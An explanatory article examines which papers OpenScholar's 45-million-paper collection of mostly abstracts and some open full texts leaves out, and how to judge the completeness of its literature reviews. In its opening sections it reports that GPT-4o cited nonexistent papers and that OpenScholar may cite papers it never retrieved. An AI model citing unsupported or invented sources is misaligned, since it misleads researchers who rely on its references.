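# What OpenScholar's open-access paper collection leaves out, and how to judge the completeness of its literature reviews

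## What OpenScholar is and what open access means

OpenScholar is a free, open-source AI system that answers questions about the scientific literature. A researcher types a question in ordinary language and gets several paragraphs with numbered citations, each tied to a passage in a paper. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built it with collaborators at Meta and four other universities. They released a preprint and a public demo in November 2024, and *Nature* published the final paper on 4 February 2026.

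The OpenScholar team started from the problem that general chatbots handle references badly. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78–90% of the research papers it cited did not exist. In the University of Washington press release *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), lead author Akari Asai recalls an early attempt to pair a model with Google's search data. The answers cited papers of doubtful relevance, or only one paper, or a random blog post. So the team gave the system a fixed collection of scientific papers, which Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes as 45 million open-access papers. Price (2024), in *Research Tools (Prototype): University of Washington & Allen Institute for AI*, noted that the demo searched only open-access computer science papers at launch. A review written from such a collection can be entirely accurate and still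 omit papers that require a subscription.

### From question to answer

OpenScholar uses retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters and is hard to inspect or update. Lewis and colleagues gave the model a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question, a retriever fetched the best-matching chunks, and the model wrote its answer using both the question and the chunks. Replacing the text collection updates such a system without changing the model. The model can still use what it learned in training, however. On one set of test questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document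 contained the answer. This ability can help when retrieval fails, but it also creates a risk in a tool for scientists. In Ai2's launch post, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, Asai (2024) warns that OpenScholar may cite a paper it never retrieved, drawing on what the model learned in training, and that the paper may not exist.

OpenScholar consists of a datastore, a retriever with a reranker, and a language model. The datastore is a searchable collection of text, cut into passages of up to 250 words. The retriever converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts cover similar subjects, and picks the 100 passages closest to the question. Keyword and web searches add more candidates. The reranker, a slower model, then scores each candidate directly against the question and keeps the best few. *OpenScholar*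 (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports keeping ten passages for questions that need several papers, with no more than three from any one paper.

The language model writes a draft from these passages. It then writes up to three sentences of criticism, for instance that the draft covers results on only one type of task. If the criticism points to missing content, the system runs another search and adds what it finds. The model revises the draft for each point in turn, then checks that every statement that needs a citation has one. The team trained a small model for this work, OpenScholar-8B, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The pipeline can also use GPT-4o as the writer (OpenScholar-GPT-4o). The team estimated in the preprint that this costs about five cents a question, compared with a third of a cent for the small model.

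OpenScholar can draw on 45 million papers, but it cites very few of them in each answer. According to the preprint, OpenScholar-8B cited an average of 9.65 papers per answer in computer science and 6.25 in biomedicine.

### The headline results, and their date

According to the abstract of the *Nature* version, reprinted by Price (2026) in *Journal Article*, OpenScholar-8B beat GPT-4o by 6.1% in correctness and PaperQA2, another literature-review system, by 5.5%. The preprint's abstract gave 5% and 7%, but its results table matches the *Nature* figures, with scores of 51.1 for OpenScholar-8B, 45.0 for GPT-4o and 45.6 for PaperQA2. The table also shows that these "percentages" are points on a 100-point scale and come from 100 computer science questions.

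Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with expert-written answers. In the *Nature* version, they preferred OpenScholar-8B's answers 51% of the time, OpenScholar-GPT-4o's 70%, and those of GPT-4o without the pipeline 32%.

All the models in these comparisons date from 2024. GPT-4o is the May 2024 release, and PaperQA2 also ran on GPT-4o. According to *Nature*'s own news story, which Price quotes, AI companies have since used similar methods to add "deep research" tools to their commercial models and greatly improved their accuracy. Ai2 has also built later systems on OpenScholar's findings, and its *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced the newest of its research agents on 1 December 2026. The 6.1 points therefore apply to 2024 systems and are a poor guide to how OpenScholar compares with the tools researchers can use today.

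For anyone worried about missing papers, a footnote in the preprint probably matters more than the age of the models. In it, the team acknowledges that they ran PaperQA2 without access to licence-protected papers, which may have lowered its performance. Both systems therefore worked without the paywalled literature, so the 5.5-point difference between them does not measure what that literature would have added.

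### Free to read and free to reuse

"Open access" has a strict sense and a loose one. The strict sense comes from the Budapest Open Access Initiative of 2002, which required that a paper be free to read and reuse, including by software that crawls and indexes it. Piwowar, Priem and colleagues (2018), in *The state of OA*, equate this roughly with the CC BY licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse a work if they credit its author. For their own counting they used the loose sense, free to read online on the publisher's site or in a repository, and *Discipline-specific open access publishing practices and barriers to change* does the same. Below, "open access" has the loose sense, "openly licensed" describes papers whose licence also permits copying and reuse, and "paywalled" describes papers whose full text (the body, as opposed to the title and abstract) requires a subscription or payment.

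A paper can become free to read by several routes, which librarians name after colours and metals. *Open access*, a help page for OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research works, gives the share of each.

| Route | Where the free copy is | Licence to reuse | Share of works in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | A journal in which every article is free | Yes | 5%, and another 5% in "diamond" journals, which charge authors nothing |
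| Hybrid | A subscription journal, which opens the single article | Yes | 3% |
| Green | A repository, while the publisher charges for its own version | Any or none | 21% |
| Bronze | The publisher's site | None that a reader can identify | 4% |
| Closed | Nowhere on these routes | None | 63% |

*The state of OA* is itself a gold paper because it appeared in PeerJ, a journal that makes all its articles free. The OpenScholar paper is an open article in a subscription journal, *Nature*. Nature Asia's Japanese press release, *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善*, lists it as open access, and it counts as hybrid if it carries an open licence, as such articles normally do. Its preprint had already been in the arXiv repository for 14 months, so if *Nature* had kept its version behind the paywall, anyone could still have read the preprint, and the paper would have counted as green.

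Edward Lorenz's "Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow", the founding paper of chaos theory, is an example of bronze open access. It appeared in 1963 in a journal of the American Meteorological Society, which makes its journal articles free to read a year after publication. But the paper came out decades before open licences existed, and being free to read does not by itself give anyone permission to copy it into a database.

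Bronze and green papers can be open in one sense but not the other. Unpaywall, a service that finds free copies of papers, notes that repository copies can have any licence or none. Which route is most common depends on who is counting and which works they include. Piwowar and colleagues looked only at journal articles and found that bronze was the most common, whereas green leads by a wide margin in OpenAlex, which covers works of every kind.

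*Ethical Principles and Practices in HIV Acquisition Research in Humanitarian Crises* reviewed 41 articles and checked the access status of each. It found 14 gold articles, 6 green, 1 bronze and 20 with no free version. A collection of every free copy could therefore hold 21 of the 41. A collection that required an open licence could hold only the 14 gold articles and any green copies that had such a licence.

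The OpenScholar preprint and launch post give different descriptions of which papers the system uses. The preprint lists as a limitation that the system "does not use license-protected papers during inference time", that is, while it is answering a question, as opposed to during training. The launch post says the datastore includes only open-access papers, out of respect for licences and copyright, and that this can significantly weaken answers in fields where paywalled papers are more common. Both descriptions exclude the full text of an ordinary paywalled article, though its public abstract can still be used in an answer. They don't obviously agree on Lorenz's paper, which is free to read but not openly licensed. Whether the collection includes such papers depends on how Ai2 assembled it.

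### How complete a review has to be

Whether a missing paper matters depends on what the reader wants. A quick answer needs enough sound sources to be right, and one good paper may be enough. In a narrative review, an author who knows the field selects and discusses the work that shaped it. The review should cover the important papers and the main disagreements, but readers don't expect it to include everything. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every eligible study through a documented search, and they state their rules for including or excluding each one.

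The difference can be measured for one small topic in meteorology. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used as its benchmark an earlier systematic search for the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe thunderstorms to western Europe. That search covered Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies, and found 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Four were specifically about the plume, 14 more made it an integral part of their argument, and 84 mentioned it in passing.

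One or two of the four would be enough for someone who only wants to know what a Spanish plume is. A narrative review would need all 18 of the substantial articles. The benchmark review also needed the other 84, because one of its central findings was that meteorologists use the term for different things (a dry airstream aloft, the wider weather pattern, or both). A passing mention is as much evidence of usage as a whole paper.

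The standard measure of completeness is recall, the share of all relevant papers that a search found:

recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers that exist

If a topic has 20 relevant papers and a search finds 15 of them, its recall is 75%, however many irrelevant papers it also returns. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find the Spanish plume articles. OpenScholar was not among them, so the results don't directly measure its recall, but they give a sense of the range. The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 42 of the 102 articles, a recall of 41%. After one of the researchers signed in to a university library's subscriptions, the same agent found 82, or 80%. Recall also depends on which articles count as relevant. The five tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial articles, or 22% to 67%.

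Precision is the share of returned papers that are relevant, and a tool can do well on precision but badly on recall, or the reverse. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, reports that Elicit, a commercial research assistant, had higher precision than completed evidence-synthesis searches but lower sensitivity (another name for recall). Checking that every reference in an answer is relevant tests only precision.

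On this scale, a single OpenScholar answer could not replace a systematic search even if every paper were free to read. Ten relevant papers would be about 10% of the Spanish plume literature. They could also be more than half of the 18 substantial articles, which would be a respectable basis for a short narrative review if the system had access to the right ten and picked them. According to Nature Asia's English press release, *Computer science* (2026), the authors emphasise that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

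One of OpenScholar's published measures, "citation recall", is easy to confuse with recall of the literature. It is the share of statements in an answer that their citations support. An answer about the Spanish plume that drew on a single paper, with every statement properly cited to it, would score 100% on citation recall, but its recall of the literature would be 1%.

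## What the 45 million papers consist of

OpenScholar's datastore contains only the title and abstract for most of its 45 million papers. It probably has the full text of between 9 and 11 million. That range is an estimate, because Ai2's data card gives the split only for earlier versions. Full texts made up about a fifth of the documents in the version the OpenScholar team used for its tests.

The datastore can't hold 45 million whole articles. In the preprint, Asai and colleagues report that it contains 234 million passages, an average of 5.2 per paper. That is at most 1,300 words per paper, while a research article usually has several thousand.

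### From Semantic Scholar to the datastore

The papers come from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's free search engine for research, which collects records from publishers, archives such as arXiv and PubMed, and the open web. Its database, the Semantic Scholar Academic Graph (S2AG), covers more than 200 million papers joined by 2.4 billion citation links, according to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Price, 2025). Each record has the paper's title, authors and often its abstract, which publishers usually make public even when the article is behind a paywall.

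Ai2 keeps full texts in a separate collection, the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, or S2ORC (pronounced "stork"). Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *S2ORC*, describe its first release, which covered 81.1 million papers. Semantic Scholar had a PDF for 28.9 million of them. The team extracted the text with software but released it only for papers that met at least one of four conditions:

- The paper came from arXiv, the preprint repository for physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields.
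- It came from the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in computational linguistics.
- It came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of biomedical articles.
- Unpaywall listed its DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) as open access.

Only 8.1 million of the 28.9 million papers passed. For the rest, the team left out the text and kept at most the list of references. A copy on an author's home page could bring a paper into Semantic Scholar, but its text could enter S2ORC only if the paper met one of the four conditions.

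A paper can pass this test without an open licence. Authors who post to arXiv can choose licences that aren't open, and Unpaywall's open-access count includes bronze papers, which are free to read but have no open licence. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) had to filter Ai2's collection by licence because they wanted only openly licensed text for training language models. This resolves most of the ambiguity in the OpenScholar team's description of its sources. The full texts are free to read but not necessarily openly licensed, and the "license-protected" papers that the preprint excludes are almost certainly the paywalled ones.

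OpenScholar draws on S2ORC through another collection, peS2o. Soldaini and Lo (2023), in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset*, combined full texts from S2ORC with titles and abstracts from S2AG. They made peS2o to train language models, so they wanted a large amount of clean English prose, whereas someone reviewing the literature wants every relevant paper, including the short, old and badly scanned ones. The OpenScholar team split version 3 of peS2o into passages and attached the paper's title to each passage.

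### Full texts and abstracts in version 2

Soldaini and Lo's data card, the page that documents the collection, lists exact counts for version 2. The shares and averages below are calculated from those counts.

| Part of version 2 | Documents | Share of documents | Words | Share of words | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full texts, from S2ORC | 8.3 million | 21% | 36.3 billion | 86% | 4,382 words |
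| Titles and abstracts, from S2AG | 30.7 million | 79% | 5.9 billion | 14% | 194 words |
| Total | 39.0 million | | 42.3 billion | | |

The number of papers is a poor guide to how much a collection like this contains. Version 1 had 59.5 million abstracts and 8.3 million full texts, for a total of about 68 million documents. Version 2 has the same full texts and the same closing date, but over 40% fewer documents. The only change Soldaini and Lo describe is an added filter to remove badly scanned abstracts.

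The card describes peS2o as a collection of roughly 40 million open-access papers. That is accurate for the full texts, which had to pass S2ORC's test for open access. The abstracts were drawn from 91.1 million S2AG records. Soldaini and Lo list filters on the abstracts' language, length, date and text quality, but none on access, and these filters are very unlikely to have removed every paper that wasn't open access. Most papers with a public abstract don't have an open full text that Ai2 could identify. In the first release of S2ORC, 73.4 million papers had an abstract from the publisher, while 8.1 million had open full text.

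So the datastore can contain abstracts of paywalled papers, and it probably contains millions of them. But Asai writes in the launch post that "the datastore includes only open-access papers". This is true only if it refers to the text in the datastore, since the abstracts are public, or if the team excluded paywalled papers with a further test that neither the card nor the preprint mentions.

Anyone with some programming skill could estimate the paywalled share from the data. Every document in peS2o has a Semantic Scholar identification number and a label for its source (s2orc for a full text, s2ag for a title and abstract). Looking up a few hundred randomly chosen s2ag documents would give a fair estimate.

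The same check could show whether the collection includes some papers twice. S2AG also has records for papers whose full text is in S2ORC, and the card lists no step that removes those records from the abstract part. If they are still there, the collection has fewer distinct papers than documents. In version 2, the difference could be up to 8.3 million.

### An estimate for version 3

The datastore that the OpenScholar team released with its demo uses version 3 of Ai2's *peS2o* dataset, which runs to October 2024. The dataset's file listing includes a folder for version 3, but the dataset card describes only versions 1 and 2, so the number of full texts has to be inferred from the number of passages.

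Suppose that full texts in version 3 are as long as those in version 2. A text of 4,382 words fills 17 blocks of 250 words and part of another, so 18 passages. An average abstract fits into one. If F is the number of full texts in millions, and the remaining 45 − F million documents are abstracts, then:

18F + (45 − F) = 236

F = 191 ÷ 17 ≈ 11.2

The 236 million on the right lies between the preprint's two figures, 237 million passages in its introduction and 234 million in its description of the datastore. Using either would change the result by only about 0.1 million. The launch post says about 250 million, which would give 12 million full texts. Some abstracts are longer than 250 words and fill two passages. If abstracts averaged 1.2 passages, the estimate would fall to 10.8 million. On these assumptions, version 3 has roughly 11 to 12 million full texts, about a quarter of its documents.

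The weakest assumption is the length of the full texts. Kandpal and colleagues extracted the openly licensed full texts from version 3 and got 6.3 million papers with 35.7 billion words, so version 3 has at least 6.3 million full texts. They average about 5,700 words, well above version 2's average of 4,382. Longer texts fill more passages, so fewer of them fit into the same total number of passages.

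Their figures give a better estimate of about 9.3 million full texts, or a fifth of the documents. The 6.3 million licensed papers fill about 146 million passages, which leaves 90 million for the other 38.7 million documents. If those were all abstracts, they would need only about 39 million passages, so 51 million are left over. A full text of the version 2 length takes 17 more passages than an abstract, so the surplus could hold about 3 million full texts in addition to the 6.3 million licensed papers.

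The size of S2ORC also supports the lower figure. In January 2023 it had 11.3 million full texts, 73% of which passed peS2o's filters. A search index that Ai2 built from S2ORC in 2025 had 11.7 million. If that index covered nearly all of S2ORC and the same share passed the filters for version 3, about 8.6 million full texts would remain. Neither condition is certain, but together with the licensed papers, this estimate makes 9 million more likely than 11 or 12 million.

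Abstract-only documents supply about one in seven passages under either estimate, so most of the text the retriever searches comes from the body of papers. Between a third and just under half of the full texts are free to read but not openly licensed under Kandpal and colleagues' definition. That definition includes CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC0 and the public domain, but excludes licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions.

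### What the other filters remove

A paper that is free to read may still be missing from the collection. Soldaini and Lo began with 11.3 million full texts that had passed the open-access test and kept 8.3 million. They removed the other 3 million because of language, age, length or text quality, although some of these may remain as abstracts. They used partly different rules, including the filter for scanning errors, to cut the 91.1 million S2AG records to 30.7 million.

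| Filter | Applies to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| English only | Both parts | Papers in other languages |
| Published after 1969 | Both parts | Older papers, free or not |
| Must have a title and an abstract | Full texts | Articles without an abstract, as many letters and editorials are |
| At least 500 words and five paragraphs | Full texts | Short notes, corrections and meeting abstracts |
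| Between 50 and 1,000 words | Abstracts | Papers with an abstract of only a sentence or two, and very long summaries |
| Limits on rare and repeated words | Both parts, with different rules | Garbled text, and possibly some sound specialist text |
| Fewer than five traces of broken scanning | Abstracts from sources likely to include scans | Abstracts with words split into single letters |
| Running text only | Full texts | Figures, tables and reference lists, while the paper itself stays |

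To filter papers by language, Soldaini and Lo identified the language of each paragraph in a full text and took the most common one as the language of the paper. For an S2AG document, they checked only the title and abstract. An article in Spanish with an English abstract can therefore appear in the datastore as an abstract, even if the whole article is free and openly licensed. When Lo and colleagues built S2ORC, they had already removed 15.2 million records whose main language was not English.

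Soldaini and Lo excluded papers from before 1970 because their text often comes from scans and contains errors that can't be corrected automatically. Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos is a bronze paper, so it could pass S2ORC's open-access test, but it is seven years too old for peS2o. Version 3 of peS2o also starts on 1 January 1970. If someone asks OpenScholar where chaos theory came from, the datastore can supply only later papers that describe Lorenz's work. OpenScholar can find the original only through the live searches it runs alongside the datastore.

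In medicine and other quantitative fields, missing tables may matter as much as missing papers. A clinical trial typically reports its main result in the text and puts the results for each subgroup, dose and side effect in tables. OpenScholar could retrieve a passage from such a trial, cite it correctly and still lack the number a reviewer needs. When Lo and colleagues converted PDFs for S2ORC, they also removed equations from the body text, so the collection may include a mathematical paper without its central formula.

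The limits on rare and repeated words are cruder. Soldaini and Lo used a list of how often words occur on the web and removed any section of a full text whose words were, on average, too rare. This removes text garbled by a scanner, but it could also remove a passage full of chemical or species names. Another rule drops a full text if its most frequent word makes up 7.5% or more of it. In English that word is usually "the", which makes up roughly 6 or 7% of ordinary prose, so the limit is not far above normal. The card doesn't give the number of papers lost to each rule, and it is hard to say how many sound papers were removed.

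S2ORC also has a gap in grey literature, which is research published outside journals and books. The software Lo and colleagues used to read PDFs works badly on dissertations, reports and slides, so they tried to remove such documents before processing. A government report or doctoral thesis may therefore be missing even if it is free to read.

### The tested version and Ai2's later indexes

OpenScholar's published scores come from version 2 of its datastore. Asai and colleagues explain in a footnote that they had built their models and most of their test questions before version 3 existed. The version used in the comparison with GPT-4o and PaperQA2 had 39 million documents, 8.3 million of them full texts, and ended in January 2023. Experts set the marking criteria for the computer science questions in July 2024, and those who wrote model answers in several fields finished in September 2024.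 OpenScholar depended on its live searches for anything published in the 18 to 20 months between the end of the datastore and those dates.

In their one comparison of the versions, the team ran the computer science questions against both and plotted the publication years of the top 20 papers retrieved. With version 3, many of the papers dated from 2023 and 2024, although the team had trained the retriever on version 2. So the retriever can find newer papers once they are in the datastore. The comparison covers only publication dates, not whether the answers became more correct or more complete.

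*Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's next system, a free question-answering tool, and reports its full texts and abstracts separately. The tool searches one index of passages from 11.7 million full-text papers in S2ORC and another of more than 100 million abstracts in Semantic Scholar. Counted the same way, OpenScholar's 45 million papers would be some 9 to 11 million full texts and about 35 million abstracts. The newer tool can therefore search about three times as many abstracts but only slightly to moderately more full texts.

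The passage counts of the two systems are not comparable, because Scholar QA's 285.6 million passages can be longer than OpenScholar's (up to 480 tokens, or word fragments, which is around 350 words) and neighbouring passages overlap by a sentence. Singh and colleagues worked directly from S2ORC, so the filters that Soldaini and Lo designed for training data may not have applied, and Scholar QA may include some short papers that OpenScholar lacks.

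According to Ai2, Scholar QA has since become the report-writing function of Asta, its set of research tools, and outside developers can search the full-text passages through Semantic Scholar's API. Singh and colleagues state that Ai2 keeps adding new articles to both indexes, so the 11.7 million figure is for 2025. The OpenScholar team's downloadable datastore does not receive these additions. Someone who installs it in December 2026 will get no papers from the previous 26 months, open or paywalled, unless a live search finds them.

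## How a paywalled paper can reach an answer, and what is lost

A paywalled paper can reach an OpenScholar answer through its public abstract or through an open paper that describes it. If the publisher withholds the abstract from databases, a description in an open paper is usually the only route.

### The search, step by step

The ten passages behind a draft come from a much larger pool of candidates, which OpenScholar gathers through three searches. Asai and colleagues describe them in the preprint:

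1. The datastore search supplies the 100 passages closest to the question.
2. The language model turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, whose search handles long questions badly. For each keyword search, OpenScholar takes the abstracts of the ten most cited papers.
3. A web search through You.com returns ten results from academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed. OpenScholar adds the full text if a paper is open access, and only the abstract if it isn't.

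Together the searches return between just over 100 and about 1,000 candidates. After the reranker scores them, the system adds a scaled citation count to each score and then picks the ten. If the model's self-criticism calls for more material, OpenScholar repeats the searches with a new query.

The abstract of a paywalled paper can enter through any of the three searches, but its full text can't enter at all.

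In OpenScholar's keyword search, citation counts determine which papers it retrieves, before the reranker has assessed their relevance. In the reranking, they can move a highly cited paper above a slightly more relevant one. A new or specialised paper is therefore at a disadvantage in both steps, whether or not it is paywalled.

Most candidate passages never reach the language model. It receives ten, with at most three from any one paper, so the first draft rests on four to ten papers. When the team removed the reranker, which chooses those passages, OpenScholar-8B's citation accuracy score on the computer science questions fell from 47.9 to 28.2. Someone who runs the system locally could let more papers through, since the trained model still performed well with 20 passages, although the untrained Llama model of the same size got worse beyond ten.

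### Three trials of one drug

Suppose three trials of the same migraine drug are equally relevant to a question. The Leeds trial is open access, and its full text fills 18 passages, which is about average. The Lyon trial is paywalled but has a public abstract. The Osaka trial is paywalled, and its publisher doesn't release the abstract.

| Step | Leeds (open) | Lyon (abstract only) | Osaka (no abstract) |
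|---|---|---|---|
| Datastore search | Any of 18 passages can match | One passage can match | Nothing to match |
| Keyword search | Abstract, if the trial is cited enough | Abstract, if the trial is cited enough | Perhaps a title, but no text to pass on |
| Web search | Full text | Abstract | Nothing |
| Reranking | Up to three passages kept | One passage kept | Nothing |
| Further search | New passages on the missing point | The same abstract again | Nothing |

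The Leeds trial has far more chances in the datastore search. If each passage had a 5% chance of making the top 100, independently of the others, the Lyon trial would appear there 5% of the time and the Leeds trial about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The real gap is smaller, because an abstract is usually closer to the question than an average passage from the body, and passages from one paper tend to match or miss together. The other two searches also give the Lyon abstract another chance.

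The cap of three passages per paper helps the Lyon trial because it prevents a long open paper solely about this drug from filling all ten places. At least seven must go to other papers. The two trials still aren't equal, because the Leeds trial can supply one passage each on its method, main result and side effects.

The effect of the citation weighting depends on a paper's age and fame. The preprint doesn't give the weight, so this example assumes that relevance is scored from 0 to 1 and citations add at most 0.1. The Lyon abstract scores 0.80 for relevance, an older review scores 0.77, and only one place is left. If the Lyon trial is new and gets only 0.01 for citations, while the review gets 0.08, the review is selected with a total of 0.85 to the abstract's 0.81. If the Lyon trial were the famous first test of the drug, the weighting would help it instead. Whether the weighting puts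 paywalled papers at a disadvantage overall depends on whether open papers are cited more.

The Osaka trial drops out at the start. If the language model cites it anyway, from memory, no retrieved text supports the statement.

### What an abstract leaves out

An abstract in peS2o is on average about 4% as long as a full text. Authors use that space for the question, the design and the main result. They often leave out method details, most side effects, subgroup results, secondary outcomes that showed no effect, and the study's limitations.

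Suppose the Lyon abstract reports that the drug prevented two migraine days a month. The full article adds that one patient in five stopped taking it because of nausea, that it did not help patients over 60, and that the trial excluded anyone with heart disease. From the abstract, OpenScholar can write a correct and properly cited sentence about the two days prevented. If it then critiques its draft and searches for side effects, it can find them only in the Leeds paper. The answer will describe the side effects seen in Leeds, and a reader may well assume they apply to the drug in general.

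An abstract can also contain errors. Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, checked 44 articles from each of six leading medical journals. Depending on the journal, 18% to 68% of abstracts gave data that disagreed with the article or did not appear in it. The articles date from 1996 and 1997, and guidelines for trial abstracts have come out since, so the rate may be lower now. Many of the discrepancies were probably minor, but OpenScholar cannot detect even a serious one when it has only the abstract.

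Null results are a particular problem. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome. It found "spin" in 58% of the abstracts' conclusions, meaning they presented the treatment more favourably than the result justified, for example by stressing a secondary outcome. The conclusions in the main texts weren't much better, at 50%. But the main text also has the results and methods sections, where a reader or a language model can find what the trial set out to measure.

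Short texts are also harder to find. The commentator's blog downes.ca discusses a test of Scopus AI, Elsevier's search assistant, with questions about "electromagnons". The assistant performed poorly. Physicists use that word in the body of their papers but usually shorten it to "magnons" in abstracts. OpenScholar's retriever compares meanings, so it should handle this mismatch better, though its keyword search of Semantic Scholar may not. Westergaard and colleagues (2018) ran text-mining software on 15 million full-text articles and on their abstracts alone. The full texts gave consistently better results for tasks such as linking genes to diseases. That software was much simpler than current language models, but those models also can't find a link that appears only in text they aren't given.

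The published tests of OpenScholar don't measure this loss. Asai and colleagues removed the reranker, the self-criticism and the citation check one at a time, but didn't run the system on abstracts alone. Two of their three single-paper tests, SciFact and PubMedQA, are built on PubMed abstracts, so an abstract is normally enough to answer the questions. The third, QASA, has questions that require details from the body of papers, but those papers are about AI and machine learning. A fairly easy way to test the loss directly would be to take questions about papers with full text in peS2o, hide everything but the abstracts, and compare the answers with those generated from the full text.

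Some abstracts are also damaged by the time they reach a database. *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues* (Kim, Holst and Ginis, 2026) checked 10,000 abstracts of English-language journal articles that had been cited at least once. A language model did most of the checking, after agreeing with human judges on 96% of a set of 1,000. It rejected 1,205 abstracts (12%). The largest group, 353, had too little content, often because the database had kept only the conclusion. One gives a recurrence rate without naming the disease. Other rejected abstracts contain a cookie notice, a citation or a piece of the introduction. The rejection rate was about 20% for papers from before 2000 and 6.5% for those from 2020 onwards.

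These figures are for OpenAlex. Semantic Scholar assembles its abstracts separately, so its rate may differ. The peS2o filters should remove some of the damaged abstracts, because many of the truncated ones that Kim and colleagues found stop at exactly 200 characters, or about 30 words, and peS2o requires at least 50 words. The preprint mentions no such minimum for abstracts from the live searches.

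### Publishers that withhold abstracts

Anyone can usually read the abstract of a paywalled paper on the publisher's website. But a database can copy and redistribute the abstract only if the publisher permits it or at least doesn't object, and since 2022 two of the largest publishers have objected.

Many databases get their abstracts from Crossref, the organisation that registers DOIs, and publishers decide whether to deposit abstracts there. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) found that Crossref had abstracts for 52% of recent journal articles in October 2024, up from 21% in September 2020. OpenAlex also collected abstracts from PubMed and publishers' websites, and inherited others from Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued database. It had abstracts for 83% of articles from 2022 to 2024, but then lost many of Elsevier's. The table below combines Kramer's findings with those in Crossref's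 *i4oa hall of fame 2023 edition* and *OpenAlex* (2025), a guide to the catalogue.

| Publisher | Abstracts deposited in Crossref | Abstracts removed from OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | None | Paywalled articles, November 2024: about 1.1 million recent ones and up to 11.5 million in all |
| Springer Nature | Only for articles under a CC BY licence | Paywalled articles, November 2022: total not published |
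| Taylor & Francis, IEEE, American Chemical Society | None in 2023 or 2024 | No removal reported |
| Wiley | Since August 2023, reaching 77% of recent articles by the end of that year | No removal reported |

Augustyn (2023), an OpenAlex user, reported in *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?* that most of Springer Nature's abstracts had vanished from the data, including those for *Nature*. An OpenAlex staff member replied that OpenAlex had removed "quite a few" because of copyright and licensing, and that most had come from Microsoft Academic Graph without an open licence. The removal of Elsevier's abstracts had a larger effect on recent papers. OpenAlex had held abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's articles from 2022 to 2024, but the figure was 22.5% by September 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2025), which summarises an article by the librarian Aaron Tay. Tay's explanation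 is that abstracts are now valuable to AI companies, so publishers would rather license them to those companies than give them away.

OpenAlex has 107.3 million records without an abstract, 40% of its total, but this is a poor measure of what publishers withhold because many of these records are editorials, tables of contents and other items that never had one. Missing abstracts do limit tools that depend on them. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Logic Mill, a system for matching patents with research papers, has to leave out every document without an abstract, including paywalled articles from Elsevier and Springer Nature.

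There is less evidence about Semantic Scholar, which OpenScholar uses. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* states that the database distributes abstracts "where allowed by licensing", but doesn't list the publishers that don't allow it. In the mailing-list discussion that followed Kramer's *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (2024), Tay reported that Elicit and Undermind, two search tools built on Semantic Scholar, had begun showing users a notice that certain abstracts were withheld at the content owner's request. Tay had seen this only with Springer and Elsevier, so the same two publishers have probably restricted Semantic Scholar as well. But these are one librarian's observations, and they don't include the number of records affected.

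Abstracts of open-access papers are readily available. Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, requested the abstracts of 4,000 open-access biomedical articles from 2024. Semantic Scholar returned 98.3% of them and Crossref 75.4%. Crossref returned none of the 360 from Elsevier. Semantic Scholar failed to return only 67 across all publishers, so it must have had at least 293 of the Elsevier abstracts, evidently from sources other than Crossref. But the sample contained no paywalled articles, which are the ones that publishers withhold.

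How much this affects OpenScholar probably depends on a paper's date. OpenScholar's downloadable datastore ends in October 2024, the month before OpenAlex removed Elsevier's abstracts, so it may well hold paywalled abstracts that the live databases have since lost. A later paper can reach an answer only through the keyword and web searches, and if Semantic Scholar can't distribute its abstract, the web search is the only remaining route. That route is fairly likely to work in biomedicine, because PubMed shows abstracts for most articles, paywalled or not. An engineering paper from a publisher that withholds abstracts may be in the same position as the Osaka trial.

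### When an open paper describes a paywalled one

The Osaka trial can still influence an answer if an open paper discusses it. A review article might say that a trial in Osaka found no benefit, and OpenScholar can retrieve that passage like any other. One open systematic review may summarise dozens of paywalled trials, often with details that their abstracts lack. For a quick answer, it may be the best source available.

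OpenScholar will normally cite the review and not the trial, because peS2o leaves out reference lists. If the passage credits the finding to "[14]", the entry identifying [14] as the Osaka trial is missing. A reader who counts the papers in the answer will conclude that OpenScholar missed the trial, even though the answer includes its result.

This can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If three open papers mention the Osaka trial, an answer may cite all three for the same finding, making one trial look like three independent sources. OpenScholar's measures of citation accuracy won't reveal this, since each cited passage does support the statement.

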